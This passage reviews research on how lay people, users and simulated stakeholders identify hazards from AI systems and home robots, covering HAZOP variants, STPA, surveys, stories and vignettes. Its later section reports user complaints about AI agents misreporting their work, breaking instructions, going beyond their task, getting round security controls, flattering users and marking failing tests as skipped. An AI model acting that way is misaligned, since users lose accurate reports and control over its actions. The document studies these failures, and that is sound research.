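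In a questionnaire after the session, 75% of the pupils who answered the question thought they would have missed at least one hazard without EHAZOP. These hazards were dehumanisation, lack of privacy and cultural flattening. Menon and colleagues don't report how many of the 13 pupils answered, but an exact 75% would mean that four, eight or twelve did. When asked about the method's strengths, the pupils gave teamwork 97% and the structured "what if?" questions 85%.

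Most of the researchers thought they could have found one hazard, lack of privacy, without EHAZOP. The method may help beginners find hazards that are obvious to specialists. That would be useful in a classroom, or for a patient group preparing to meet a developer, but it would not help the developer much.

### How new the new hazards were

Three of the 16 entries do not appear in BS 8611, the British standard on the ethical design of robots, and Menon and colleagues call them novel. The earlier papers show that not all three came from the pupils, although a reader could easily assume they did because the table combines both workshops.

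| Hazard | Meaning | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion of confidence | The robot's prompts lead users to doubt their own feelings | Researchers' workshop |
| Lack of associative control | The robot's prompts change what users associate with company | Researchers' workshop |
| Cultural flattening | Users come to feel that they ought to adopt the culture behind the robot's prompts, and lose touch with their own | Probably the pupils' workshop |

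The first two are in the 2024 results, marked as absent from the standard. Menon and Rainer also credit them to the researchers' workshop, in a paper written before the team had fully analysed the pupils' results. The pupils probably did raise cultural flattening, since they mentioned it in their questionnaires and it is missing from the 2024 results. But the researchers already knew of the concern, because the abstract of the 2024 paper names "culture flattening" as a concern about robots in the home. The pupils may have thought of it independently and explained how an exercise coach could cause it.

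Fourteen of the 16 entries in the table have a close counterpart in the 2024 results, often in almost the same words. The exceptions are cultural flattening and the user who feels intimidated by the robot, though the second is close to a 2024 entry about a user who sees the robot as an authority because of its size. The pupils may have found many of the 14 independently, but a combined table can't show which ones. A separate list from each group would have been much more informative.

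BS 8611 is also a weak comparison list for testing whether lay people find what developers miss. It covers robots in general and names broad hazards, such as deception and robot addiction, so a specific problem missing from it may still be familiar to anyone who designs home robots. A fairer test would compare the pupils' list with one made by Pepper's developers or another team of roboticists for the same three functions.

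Menon and colleagues matched hazards to the standard's categories where they could, which could also have hidden new hazards. If a pupil had said that the robot might embarrass her grandfather in front of his friends, the record might say only "dehumanisation" or "lack of privacy". Conversely, a stricter researcher might have counted cultural flattening as part of "lack of respect for cultural diversity", which is in the standard. Menon and colleagues report no check on these decisions, and with only three new hazards in total, adding or removing one or two would matter.

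The study also had no control group, so the thirteen pupils might have found the same hazards just by talking, given a robot, an interested adult and half a day. The pupils thought they would have missed some hazards without the guide words, but this is weak evidence because people are poor judges of what they would have thought of in other circumstances. Researchers could test the guide words by asking similar groups to discuss the same functions for the same time, half of them with guide words and half without. They would need several groups of each kind, given how much similar teams differ.

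It is also unclear whether the hazards are realistic. For the hazard "lack of associative control", the 2024 paper cites research in which people's mental associations predicted their later choices. This shows that such associations matter, but not that a robot's offers would change them. Neither workshop included an independent panel to judge whether the robot could behave as described, or older people to say whether they would mind if it did.

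The pupils were also not the robot's likely users. The organisers reasonably chose them as a group that new technologies are likely to affect, but few teenagers need the robot's reminders to stretch. The UK Ministry of Defence lists drawing on operating staff's experience as an advantage of HAZOP. The pupils had no comparable experience of ageing or living alone, so they had to imagine what an older user would expect.

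But a teenager could well be the relative whom the robot calls. Pupils could have said what it would be like to get a call from a grandparent's robot during a lesson, or to wonder whether the grandparent had wanted to talk or the robot had placed the call on its own. All 16 hazards in the table happen to "the user", and none concerns the relative who answers the call or a visitor who overhears the offer. The 2024 paper does say that a robot can have many users who interact with it differently, but the guide words still refer to the expectations of "the user". A facilitator could easily correct this by going through the guide words again for each person affected. For the daughter, for example, MORE would mean more calls than she expects.

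### HCI HAZOP

In *HCI HAZOP* (2021), Colin Watson and Ahmed Kharrufa describe a similar method for human–computer interaction (HCI). Ordinary HAZOP teams often treat people as a source of error in the system, whereas HCI HAZOP treats them as participants whom the system may harm. The group otherwise proceeds much as in HAZOP. The method has had two pilots with people who had never used HAZOP.

The pilots were part of research on Universal Credit, a British welfare payment that people claim and manage through a website. The system under study was a set of proposed changes to that website, not an AI agent (Watson, 2023, *Understanding and Reducing the Negative Effects of Digitisation on Claimants’ Access*). One proposal would let people get help from their community when applying, and another would let them bring an adviser into an online session. Ten participants from the university examined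 the two proposals in separate online workshops. Watson excluded welfare claimants and advisers to see how beginners coped with the method.

Watson concludes that the method shows promise even for people with no training in it. This doesn't necessarily contradict the New South Wales warning about inexperienced groups. That warning concerns thorough studies of hazardous plants, whereas Watson needed only some plausible problems with a rough proposal. Watson's participants were university students, who are used to abstract exercises, so their success doesn't tell us how the method would suit someone who left school at 15 and is worried about the rent.

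Watson's use of the results is more original. For each proposal, Watson chose three of the less obvious problems from HAZOP work and turned them into short illustrated accounts of what could go wrong, which claimants saw in interviews and surveys. The accounts gave the cause of a problem but left out the harm, so that claimants could say for themselves what it would be. This is a sensible division of work, because people who know HAZOP look for deviations and claimants explain how those deviations would affect them. Its weakness is that claimants start from problems that somebody else has chosen.

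### STPA and the Avola study

STPA is harder to simplify, because each step depends on the one before. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) asked outsiders to help with one step and completed the rest themselves. They studied Avola, software that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola is a rule engine that applies welfare law people have translated into explicit rules, and a caseworker makes the final decision. Because Avola is not an AI agent, the study is evidence about how to involve people in STPA, and only indirectly about hazards from agents.

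Eight people took part. Four worked for the city, two worked for organisations that campaign on digital rights and open government, and two were researchers at the municipal ombudsman, which mediates between citizens and the city. No benefit claimants or developers from Avola took part. All eight participants had professional knowledge of public services or overseeing algorithms, so none was a lay participant in the ordinary sense.

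Six of them came to one of two mapping workshops, which lasted three hours each. City staff attended one, and the ombudsman researchers and campaigners attended the other. After a 20-minute example of STPA, each person received a large printed map of Avola and the organisations around it. The researchers had drawn it mainly from the city's algorithm register, a public website that describes the algorithms the city uses. Participants spent 40 minutes alone with the map and a worksheet of 11 questions, such as what was missing and where they would place themselves. They then compared notes and added to their maps for another 40 minutes.

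The researchers limited the participants to mapping because they considered a full STPA too complex for them. They then combined the six annotated maps into one control structure and wrote the losses, unsafe control actions and scenarios themselves. This was an odd choice, because mapping who controls what requires knowledge of institutions. Outsiders would have been better suited to naming losses or the contexts that make an action unsafe.

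City staff added the political chain of command, from the aldermen who commissioned Avola up to the national parliament. The campaigners instead added complaint routes that the register left out, including the data protection authority and the civil courts. They also asked who had carried out the city's risk assessments, whether anyone had repeated them, and whether they applied to the current version of the software.

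The analysis produced four main scenarios, and the paper makes it possible to trace much of what went into each.

| Scenario | From participants | From documents and research |
|---|---|---|
| A caseworker accepts a wrong recommendation and an eligible person loses benefits | A campaigner noted that the register doesn't show the conditions in which caseworkers decide; an ombudsman researcher raised out-of-date personal data | Studies of people's over-reliance on automated advice |
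| Staff handle complaints one by one and miss a repeated error | Campaigners asked how the city handled complaints and what Avola's incident reports contained; city staff described how complaints reach caseworkers | The city's rights assessment, which recorded that nobody tracked error rates |
| The ombudsman can't check how Avola implements the law | No specific contribution credited | The rights assessment, which mentions "legal tests" but doesn't describe them |
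| Campaigners can't prove a fault in court | City staff suggested legal action; campaigners and ombudsman staff objected that the register gave no results from the assessments | The rights assessment, which gives no error rate |

Out-of-date data is the clearest example of a hazard that a participant named. If a check against government records fails and the caseworker trusts Avola's answer, the city may refuse someone who is entitled to help. Otherwise, participants mostly pointed to things the register did not explain. The researchers then looked for answers in the rights assessment, which the city shared with them, and turned the gaps they found into hazards. One answer in the assessment described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

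de Troya and colleagues state that they could not have identified these hazards from the register alone. That is credible, but the register is a short public description and was never meant to be a list of hazards. The city's own documents are a harder comparison, and some of the problems were already in them. An interview question from the study quotes the rights assessment as recording a lack of "proper tools" for evaluating and auditing the algorithm. The city therefore already knew part of what the second and fourth scenarios describe. An experienced analyst with the same documents might also have thought of over-reliance on automated advice without a workshop, since it is a well-known problem. The scenarios are hypothetical, and the researchers found no evidence in the assessment that Avola had violated anyone's rights.

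### When intermediaries stand in for citizens

The ombudsman researchers added the least to the maps, although their office hears directly from citizens in trouble. They added counsellors whom citizens could turn to and some support organisations for young people, but otherwise mostly asked questions. One said the map reflected "a completely different way of thinking" from their own, which starts from the person affected. The other pointed out that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

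The small contribution from the two ombudsman staff is weak evidence of how much they knew. A control structure has a place for an alderman or a complaints office, but not for the experience of waiting six weeks for an answer with no money. If the researchers had asked for losses, or for cases in which the city had followed its procedures and still hurt someone, the ombudsman staff might have contributed most. Both also listed applied research as their expertise, so they may have had less contact with complainants than the colleagues who handle cases. Researchers who want an ombudsman's knowledge should probably invite those colleagues and ask them to bring anonymised files.

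De Troya and colleagues had good reasons to choose intermediaries. People can recognise that a decision has wronged them without knowing any law or computing, but they often need that knowledge to get it changed. Campaigners know which authority will take a complaint, and they saw at once that a freedom of information request would be too difficult for most citizens. Someone who has just lost their benefits may not know either of these things. Intermediaries can also draw on many cases, while each claimant knows mainly their own.

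Intermediaries such as advisers and ombudsmen hear only from people who ask for help. Someone who gives up after the first refusal never reaches an ombudsman, and the hazards that make people give up may be among the most serious. Intermediaries also leave out details that seem too small to pass on. Watson interviewed eight claimants and four advisers about Universal Credit and identified 110 separate matters. Some claimants carried their paperwork in a supermarket bag because they had to supply similar information repeatedly. Others described how a slow reply to an online message could lead to a sanction. An analyst could draw an arrow labelled "citizen provides data" on a diagram and be unaware of these problems.

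One of the ombudsman researchers asked whether it was clear to citizens which of their data Avola used. The workshop included no claimants, though even a few could have begun to answer that question. Without them, the researchers also had to decide what counted as a loss, and they chose wrongful refusal, declining performance and the inability to contest a decision. Claimants would probably have agreed with all three, but they might have added the humiliation of proving the same illness every year.

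Inviting claimants to a workshop may not be enough. Those in Watson's research wanted to stay anonymous and did not want to talk to other claimants, so Watson could not hold group sessions and used individual interviews and surveys instead. The man in the flat might also not want to discuss his loneliness with a group of strangers. He would probably say more in a private interview or in writing.

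## Written exercises: surveys, scenarios and vignettes

In a written exercise, each participant works alone, usually online, with written instructions instead of a facilitator. The instructions describe a system and present questions in a set order, including questions about things that people would otherwise skip.

Written exercises make it much easier to involve large numbers of people. The school workshop on EHAZOP had 13 pupils, whereas the main written studies of AI had 106 to 295 participants. Researchers also get each person's own answer instead of a group's joint list, so they can count how many people thought of each harm and check whether different kinds of people think of different harms.

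The drawback of written exercises is that nobody can ask participants what they meant. When *Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) asked how the misuse of a future technology might affect people, one participant wrote, "More people would be hurt." A facilitator would have asked who would be hurt, and how. Without such follow-up questions, written exercises tend to collect harms rather than hazards. They record that someone loses money or confidence, but often not what the system did or who else was involved.

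### PARTICIP-AI

PARTICIP-AI is a fixed sequence of survey questions for people with no expertise in AI. Mun and colleagues recruited 300 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 295 responded. They aimed for 30 people in each of ten groups, defined by five ethnic categories and two age bands. Half the participants finished within about 25 minutes.

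Participants first read about two invented technologies. "Tech-X" resembles ChatGPT. "Tech-X 10" is five to ten years away, has expert knowledge and can connect to the internet and other devices, which brings it close to an AI agent. The survey then had four parts:

1. Participants listed tasks that each technology could do, and chose the one task that they thought it would change most.
2. They described the benefits of using AI for that task, the harms if people misused it and the harms if it worked badly. Each time they named the people most affected and rated the size of the effect.
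3. They imagined that nobody ever used AI for the task, and described the harms and benefits of that.
4. They decided whether anyone should develop this use of AI, and rated their confidence.

Three researchers sorted 80 people's answers into categories by hand, and GPT-4 sorted the rest. GPT-4 agreed with the researchers only moderately to fairly well on the kinds of harm and benefit (kappa between 0.51 and 0.67), so the percentages below are approximate. One answer could fall into several categories.

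| Kind of harm | If people misuse the technology | If it works badly |
|---|---|---|
| Social and psychological, such as manipulation | 35% | 26% |
| Economic, such as lost income | 33% | 34% |
| Safety and security, such as leaked data | 22% | 8% |
| Physical, such as injury | 17% | 30% |
| Wrong output and distrust of AI | 16% | 24% |
| Lost skills and learning | 13% | 13% |
| Distrust of institutions and legal trouble | 12% | 9% |

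Asking about misuse and failure separately helped, since people named different harms for each. A developer who ranked concerns by how often people mentioned them would get the priorities wrong. Under misuse, about twice as many people named economic harm as physical harm, but they rated physical harm as larger (6.7 against 5.4 on an eight-point scale).

The third part of the survey asked participants to imagine going without the technology. HAZOP has no equivalent, because it compares a system with its intended function, not with life without it. In this part, 43% of participants named a benefit to human growth. They thought people would depend less on technology, learn more skills or turn to each other for help. One participant opposed the use of AI for grocery shopping because people would otherwise have to "go outside and interact in society". Another accepted a similar use but noted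 that people would rely less on technology without it. Both noticed a value conflict between convenience and independence or company without having to imagine a fault in the system. Asked the same question about the home robot, someone might say that, without it, the man's daughter would ring him more often herself.

Of the participants, 83% thought that someone should develop the use they had chosen. The best predictor of this decision was how harmful they thought it would be to go without the technology (a coefficient of 0.27). Their ratings of the harms from misuse and failure had coefficients of −0.08 and −0.12, neither statistically significant. People can evidently name serious harms and still want the system, so a long list of hazards does not show that they oppose it. General attitudes to AI explain part of the result. Among those who opposed the use they had chosen, 55% also thought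 that Tech-X should not exist, compared with 14% of all participants.

Participants chose their own tasks, so the survey covers a wide range of applications but has few responses about each. About 40 people chose something medical, for example, and they had different medical uses in mind. The results therefore can't show what share of any one system's hazards lay people would find. A developer could easily fix this by describing one agent and asking everyone about it.

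### What lay people and experts left out

Mun and colleagues compared the answers with experts' lists of AI harms, particularly one by Solaiman and colleagues from 2023. Lay people added distrust of AI, distrust of institutions and stalled progress to these lists, or described them in more detail than the experts had. One participant thought that failures of medical AI would lead to "decreased trust in the medical professionals". For each of the two questions about harm, about one participant in 20 mentioned distrust of institutions.

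Participants rarely raised environmental harm or data labour (the work of labelling and sorting the data that AI systems learn from), both of which experts had listed. Only about two of the 295 named an environmental benefit of leaving a use undeveloped, and one wrote that AI "requires a lot of energy". This is partly because participants were asked what would happen if AI did a particular task, whereas the labelling and much of the energy use take place before anyone gives the system a task. A question about what it takes to build the technology might have produced more of these answers, though people can't report working conditions they have never heard of.

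The lay additions look less novel when compared closely with existing lists. Solaiman and colleagues' list already had a category called "trustworthiness and autonomy", as Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger note in *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), so distrust of doctors is new only if a researcher requires a close match. An expert list by Weidinger and colleagues, which Kieslich and colleagues also summarise, includes manipulation and misinformation, two of the psychological harms that Mun and colleagues argue regulators and academics had largely overlooked. Lay people gave these harms more prominence, which is useful to know.

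Mun and colleagues do not report how many items matched or what rule they used to match them. The comparison is also uneven, because the experts classified the harms of AI in general while each lay participant spent half an hour on a single use. Giving the same form to a group of AI developers would have been a better test of what lay people add.

### Stories about chatbots and news

A story needs a place, a time, an event and people who want something, so the writer has to supply much of the context that a short survey answer leaves out. For example, a writer who sets a scene in the man's living room has to decide who else is there.

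Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024), in *My Future with My Chatbot*, asked people in the United States to write a short fictional story about the future effects of personal chatbots, good or bad. Participants first read about what chatbots could do and where they fell short. The story had to be at least 1,000 characters long, and creative, believable and plausible. The researchers promised an extra $2 to those who wrote the best 10% of stories. After writing, all participants explained in at least 50 words why the effects mattered. The whole task took 45 minutes on average.

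The researchers had told participants not to use AI and had blocked pasting into the form, but a detector still flagged 16 stories as probably machine-written. When the researchers contacted the writers, 14 withdrew, about a tenth of the 135 people recruited. The researchers removed another 15 people who had written about something else, which left 106. Any written exercise that pays strangers by the task now has this problem, and better language models have probably made it harder to detect.

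Kieslich and colleagues developed categories from the stories and recorded which ones each story contained. Individuals benefited in 47 stories and suffered in 40, while society benefited in only 5 and suffered in 26. The harms included lost creativity, isolation, unemployment, privacy violations and cheating. Most writers worried about what people would become if they relied on the chatbot, or what employers and large companies would do with it, rather than about the chatbot malfunctioning.

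Some concerns, such as a falling birth rate or people abandoning religion, each came from only one writer. Kieslich and colleagues want researchers to follow up these rare answers because they may matter greatly to a particular group. This is reasonable, since a hazard only one person thinks of may still be real. But researchers can't tell from one anonymous story, without an interview, whether the writer knew something about the hazard or made it up for the plot.

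The instructions may also have suggested some of the harms. Before writing, everyone read that chatbots had limitations in accuracy, privacy, security, bias and understanding of context. Someone who wrote a story about leaked data may have been expanding on that list. Researchers could test this by leaving the list out for half of the writers.

Sorting the stories into categories also removes the detail that makes stories worth collecting. Suppose a writer describes a daughter who stops visiting because the robot's calls seem to be enough. Under the published scheme, this becomes a worsening of human relationships, which a developer can't test. From the original story, the developer could check, for example, whether visits fall after the calls begin. A development team would learn more from reading the 106 stories than from the table of categories.

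The evidence that a writer's background affects the harms they imagine is weak. Kieslich and colleagues tested nine characteristics, including gender, age, income and chatbot use, as predictors of both desirable and undesirable effects. Only one of these 18 relationships was statistically significant, with undesirable effects appearing in 59% of stories by White participants and 44% of those by other participants. We would expect about one false positive in 18 tests at the usual 5% threshold, and the researchers call the analysis underpowered and exploratory. People who had at least sometimes experienced discrimination wrote about desirable effects less often (39% against 51%), but this difference was not significant.

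The earlier study, *Anticipating Impacts*, was designed to compare people with different expertise. Kieslich and colleagues aimed to recruit 52 each of news consumers, content creators and technology developers in the European Union, and analysed answers from 119 people. Each wrote a story of about 300 words on how generative AI could harm the news environment within five years, and suggested ways to prevent the harm. Again the researchers drew the categories from the stories rather than from an existing list of harms.

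Kieslich and colleagues report that the three groups expected different impacts. Unlike PARTICIP-AI, this study gave lay people and developers nearly the same task, but the researchers told consumers to make their main character a consumer and developers to make theirs a developer. A story about a developer will naturally contain a developer's problems, whoever writes it, so the design can't separate what each group knew from what its character was likely to encounter. The researchers could have separated the two by asking half of the developers to write about a consumer and half of the consumers to write about a developer.

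### ECHO

In a vignette study, the researchers write the story and participants judge it. *Echoes of AI Harms* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) used vignettes to link kinds of bias in AI systems to the harms people expect from them. Its method, ECHO, covered two settings, hiring and the diagnosis of disease. GPT-4 drafted scenarios for five kinds of bias. One was deployment bias, in which an organisation uses a system in a way its designers did not intend, such as letting it make decisions alone when it was built to assist a person. Each scenario took one of four viewpoints, which in the medical setting were those of a patient, marginalised groups of patients, a developer and a healthcare institution. Combining the settings, biases and viewpoints gave 40 vignettes. Each participant judged two of them and chose up to two harms for each from a fixed list.

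The 251 participants were students at two universities in Thessaloniki, mostly aged 18 to 25. Most studied science or engineering, mainly computer science, and all had attended a one-hour lecture on AI bias and harm. They were therefore closer to trainee developers than to lay participants. The study had no expert group, so it can't show how lay and expert answers differ. Tantalaki and colleagues also had GPT-4 answer the questions and pooled its answers with the students'.

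The fixed list came from an expert classification of harms, so students could not name a harm that the experts had missed. The study measured which known harms people associate with each fault. For instance, 80% of answers named damage to the patient's health and well-being when a diagnostic model was too simple for its task. When the problem was deployment bias, 47% named this harm and 42% named alienation. In hiring, the most common answer was usually a lost opportunity.

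Statistical support for the more surprising links is weak. Tantalaki and colleagues examined many combinations of bias and harm and accepted links at a lenient threshold (*p* < 0.10). One accepted link connects deployment bias in hiring with technology-enabled violence against applicants. Only about one student chose this harm (6% of answers to that vignette).

Vignettes are better for checking hazards than for finding them. If the man says that the robot might offer a call in front of his friend, researchers could describe that scene to a hundred older people and ask how much they would mind. But the researchers would not learn about the friend from a vignette unless its writer had already thought of him. Vignettes can also help users of existing agents remember similar events.

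### Prompts for developers

In the early surveys and stories from 2023 and 2024, participants were mostly imagining chatbots and invented technologies, and few could have used an agent in daily life. Later research has involved lay people in more countries. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) cites work by Hohendanner and colleagues with more than 250 participants across several countries. Researchers have also begun to ask whether language models could supply some of the same concerns at much lower cost.

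Farsight, which Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues presented in 2024, was an early version of this idea. It is for people who prototype applications by writing instructions for a language model. Farsight reads the instructions and shows news reports of related AI incidents. It also suggests possible uses, the people they might affect and the harms that might follow. The developer can edit these suggestions. In a study of 42 such prototypers, participants identified harms on their own before and after the exercise, and those who used Farsight improved.

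If a tool can improve developers' lists in one session, an unaided developers' list is too easy a comparison for testing whether lay people find what developers miss. But all 42 participants built AI applications, and the study did not compare their additions with what affected people would have said. A developer might learn from the tool to think about older users and still not imagine that accepting a call could feel like a duty.

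### Simulated stakeholders

Zhou and colleagues argue that tools like Farsight treat a language model as a single expert and mostly produce plausible but generic risks. Their method simulates many people. It starts with a few roles, such as developer, regulator and end user, and asks a language model in each role who else the system affects. After several rounds there are agents for parents, pharmacists, IT managers and others. Each agent proposes risks after seeing those from the roles connected to it. The method can then prioritize roles that link otherwise separate groups, because Zhou and colleagues expect these to produce less obvious risks.

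Zhou and colleagues tested the method on companion chatbots. The comparison list contained 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had named in eight workshops. Only 108 of these (44%) matched at least one risk from the simulated stakeholders or from two simpler ways of prompting a language model. They scored the methods using only the matched risks, so a high novelty score means that raters found a risk unobvious, not that people had missed it.

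The risk with the highest novelty score came from a simulated parent, who warned of "an unhealthy over-reliance on the chatbot" that could hold back a child's social development. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research had described this harm. Nearly a tenth of PARTICIP-AI's lay participants had also named over-reliance as an effect of misuse, and the chatbot stories included people who grew isolated as they relied on chatbots more. Language models can evidently reproduce widely shared concerns, probably because people have written about them so often.

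It is less clear whether they can supply knowledge of a particular home. A model playing a visiting friend might well produce the embarrassing offer, but it might also generate twenty other scenes, with no way to tell which of them happen in this man's flat or which he would mind. He, or people like him, would still need to check the list before a developer could use it with any confidence.

Zhou and colleagues tried something close to this with 40 young people who used chatbots often, most of them from non-Western backgrounds. They worked in 11 teams using the Futures Wheel, in which people write down a development, ask what would happen next, and then ask the same question about each answer. Before starting, five teams read a list of risks from the practitioners and six read an equally long list from the simulated stakeholders.

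Teams with the simulated list named an average of 21.1 risks, compared with 15.6 for teams with the practitioners' list. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate risks, so the whole difference was in later consequences. Teams with the simulated list also named more social, economic and environmental harms (5.6 against 2.4 per team), while teams with the practitioners' list named slightly more privacy and security harms.

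The study had only eleven teams, and part of the difference may come from participants extending whatever their list contained. Because no team started with a blank page, it is also unclear whether both lists helped or both drew attention away from problems that the young people knew from their own use of chatbots. One remedy is to let participants write their own list before showing them the simulated one. Zhou and colleagues recommend the tool only as preparation for work with real people, and say that nobody should give its output to auditors or regulators as stakeholder evidence.

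### Lay people, experts and simulated agents compared

*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) directly compares lay people, experts and language-model agents. In the study, 42 lay people and 42 experts did Futures Wheel exercises, and the agents went through the same process. The exercises covered a companion chatbot, an AI toy, a "griefbot" that offers a connection with someone who has died, and a hypothetical app for ordering one's own death. Only some of the human participants could ask for AI suggestions.

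The agents produced many systemic risks, meaning those with wide and possibly cascading effects on society. Experts named fewer risks, which were usually less systemic but more likely. Lay people raised more emotionally charged concerns, which were also less systemic. Among the sets of risks that people named, the lowest share of systemic risks was 24%. Fröhling and colleagues conclude that agents should broaden the search for risks and that people should contribute judgement, context and experience.

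That division of work is sensible, but the comparison favours the agents. The researchers wanted systemic risks and had filtered the agents' output to keep them. The raters were also experts in relevant fields rather than people who might use the products. An offer that humiliates one man in front of one friend would score very low on this measure, although he might consider it the worst thing the robot does. Even by expert standards, the agents' lists had gaps. Seven senior specialists looked at 85 of the risks the agents had listed for the three less mature products and added 19 more.

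The lay participants' emotional concerns are the most interesting result for anyone designing a home robot, because they resemble the complaints about dignity that doctors screened out of hospital reports. Ratings can't show whether the agents had found the same concerns and described them in drier language. To find out, researchers would have to match the lists item by item, using only what lay people wrote without AI suggestions. They could then show people who live with such a product the unmatched items from both lists, without saying where each came from, and ask which had happened or would matter if they did.

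## What people report after using AI agents

Most participants in the written exercises had to imagine what an AI system might do to them. People who use agents every day can describe real failures, and many do so unprompted on public forums. Researchers have collected such accounts, surveyed experienced users, watched beginners and searched incident databases. Many of the people studied are programmers, so the results are better evidence about users than about lay people.

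### Twenty-three kinds of failure

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied what they call delegation failures, in which an agent carries out a task in a way that departs from its user's expectations. The task may still succeed, as when an agent fixes a bug but also rewrites three files the user didn't mention. The term doesn't cover cases where the agent isn't good enough to find the bug. Delegation failures are unwanted behaviours as judged only by the user who set the task.

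The researchers collected 163,487 posts that about 83,000 people wrote on eight Reddit forums between January 2025 and June 2026. Several of the forums are for people who write software with tools such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The researchers also looked for forums about other uses of agents, such as office administration, but found them small and mostly inactive.

To build the taxonomy, called MANDATE, one researcher read posts in each forum until they had found 15 that described a failure. The team sorted these 120 posts into categories. A language model, GPT-5.1, then searched larger and larger samples for failures that fitted none of the categories. The researchers reviewed its suggestions and stopped when a round produced nothing new. This added six categories, for a total of 23 in seven groups. GPT-5.1 then classified the whole collection and found 6,623 instances of failure in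 4,367 posts, fewer than 3% of the collection.

The percentages below are shares of those instances. The examples come from the posts or from stories that the researchers based on them.

| Group | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure (29.0%) | Runs on without progress (15.4%); wastes time or money (9.1%); stops too early (4.5%) | An agent "thought" for half an hour, used up the day's allowance and changed nothing |
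| Adherence failure (26.8%) | Breaks an explicit instruction (13.0%); departs from the expected procedure or plan (11.5%); makes a plan the user didn't want (1.8%); keeps to a plan that events have overtaken (0.5%) | Told to fix two errors and touch nothing else, an agent rewrote large parts of the app |
| Misrepresentation (17.3%) | Misreports what it did (10.3%), the state of files or services (3.2%), which tools it has (3.1%) or what a source contains (0.8%) | An agent reported writing a document, but the file was empty |
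| Autonomy boundary failure (15.7%) | Goes beyond the task (7.5%); takes a serious step without asking (4.2%); gets round a security control (1.3%); asks when it needn't (1.2%); acts outside its role (0.8%); gives other agents too much work or power (0.6%) | Told to stay in one folder, an agent edited a file in a different project |
| Social norm violation (6.8%) | Sounds too certain (3.6%); gives in to the user against the evidence (1.4%); flatters or apologises too much (1.3%); overrates its own work (0.5%) | An agent promised that one command after another would fix a network fault, and none did |
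| Exposure of information (2.5%) | Discloses data to people or tools that shouldn't have it | A user's scanned contract came back with a stranger's address in it |
| Deceptive optimisation (1.9%) | Passes the check without doing the job | Asked to make failing tests pass, an agent marked them to be skipped |

The two most common complaints were that agents kept running without making progress, which Mittal and colleagues call unbounded or idle execution, and that agents violated instructions. One user counted 294 times that an agent tried to stop itself.

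These figures are shares of complaints, so they depend on who is complaining. Idle agents came up most in forums for people who run small models on their own computers, while flattery and false reports were more prominent in the forum about Claude. The mix also changed quickly. Over the 18 months, adherence failures fell from 31% to 21% of reported failures, while complaints about wasted time and resources became more common. A developer relying on a list of complaints from early 2025 would have had the wrong priorities by mid-2026.

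To check the classification, two researchers labelled 95 posts without seeing the model's labels. About 95% of the model's labels were right, but it found only 66% of the failures that the researchers found. The model had already tagged most of these posts, so the check provides little evidence of how many failures the model missed in the other 159,000.

Mittal and colleagues later searched the research literature and found some earlier work related to every category in the taxonomy, so the taxonomy does not show that users notice kinds of failure that specialists have overlooked. Individual posts may still contain details that would surprise a developer, but nobody has compared the posts with developers' own lists of faults.

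### Recall and recognition

Forum posts can show that a failure happens but not how many users have experienced it, so Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 frequent users of agents in July and August 2026. Most used agents many times a day, and two-thirds were aged 25 to 34. Because 45% were software engineers and 32% worked in research, few could usefully be called lay people.

The survey first tested unaided recall with an open question, asking participants to think of a time when they had used an agent and describe anything that went wrong or did not work as they expected. The rest tested prompted recognition. Each participant read definitions of five of the 23 failures, each with a story of about 150 words that GPT-5.1 had written from real posts. In one story, a user asks an agent for a couple of small changes, and the agent publishes them to the shared copy of the code without asking.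 Participants said whether they had experienced that type of failure and, if not, whether they could imagine it happening in their work.

Asked the open question, only 36 of the 73 people described a specific delegation failure, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. But after people read the descriptions, each of the 23 was recognised from experience by at least one person. The most striking example was excessive flattery or apology, which nobody had mentioned unaided but 13 of the 16 people who read its description had experienced.

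| Failure | Share of Reddit instances | Had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in to the user against the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Flatters or apologises too much | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
| Sounds too certain | 3.6% | 13 of 17 |
| Runs on without progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Gets round a security control | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |
| Passes the check without doing the job | 1.9% | 4 of 17 |
| Exposes information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |

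Neither unaided recall nor Reddit predicted how common a failure was among participants who had read about it. Mittal and colleagues found rank correlations (ρ) of −0.06 for recall and 0.03 for Reddit, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship.

Poor memory is only part of the explanation. The survey asked each person for one story. Even if all 23 failures had been equally likely to come to mind, 36 people's stories with one failure each would cover only about 18 of them on average. People may also remember an agent's flattery but not think of it as something going wrong.

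The samples behind these correlations are so small that a moderate relationship could easily go undetected. Only 14 to 17 people rated each failure. If 11 of 17 raters have encountered an idle agent, the true share among similar users could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to over 80%. The recall figures are even less precise, because they come from 36 stories spread over 23 categories.

Recognition has its own bias, since a vivid description can persuade people that something similar once happened to them. The survey did not include a made-up failure to measure how often people would say yes regardless of the description. However, participants did not always say yes, and in 64 of the 365 ratings they said the failure would not happen in their work.

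Anyone who asks people what goes wrong with an agent should therefore expect a short list, and should not treat the number of mentions as a measure of how common each problem is. The same caution applies to the survey by Mun and colleagues, in which hardly anyone named environmental harm. Researchers should first ask the open question, so that people can raise problems nobody has thought of, and then describe known failures and ask about each. For example, they could ask the man with the home robot whether anything about it has bothered him, and only then describe an offer made in front of a visitor.

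Forum posts are a good source for the descriptions. A large collection from many people covers far more than any one person remembers, even if its percentages mean little.

Recognition seems to help people with less technical knowledge too. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (Banks, 2025) reports interviews with 28 people about language models, which most of them knew as chatbots rather than agents. Banks calls them non-experts, though they included an engineer, a web developer and a data analyst. After the general questions at the start of the interviews, seven people had not mentioned any bad behaviour by the AI itself. When Banks then asked directly how AI could be bad, all but two gave an example.

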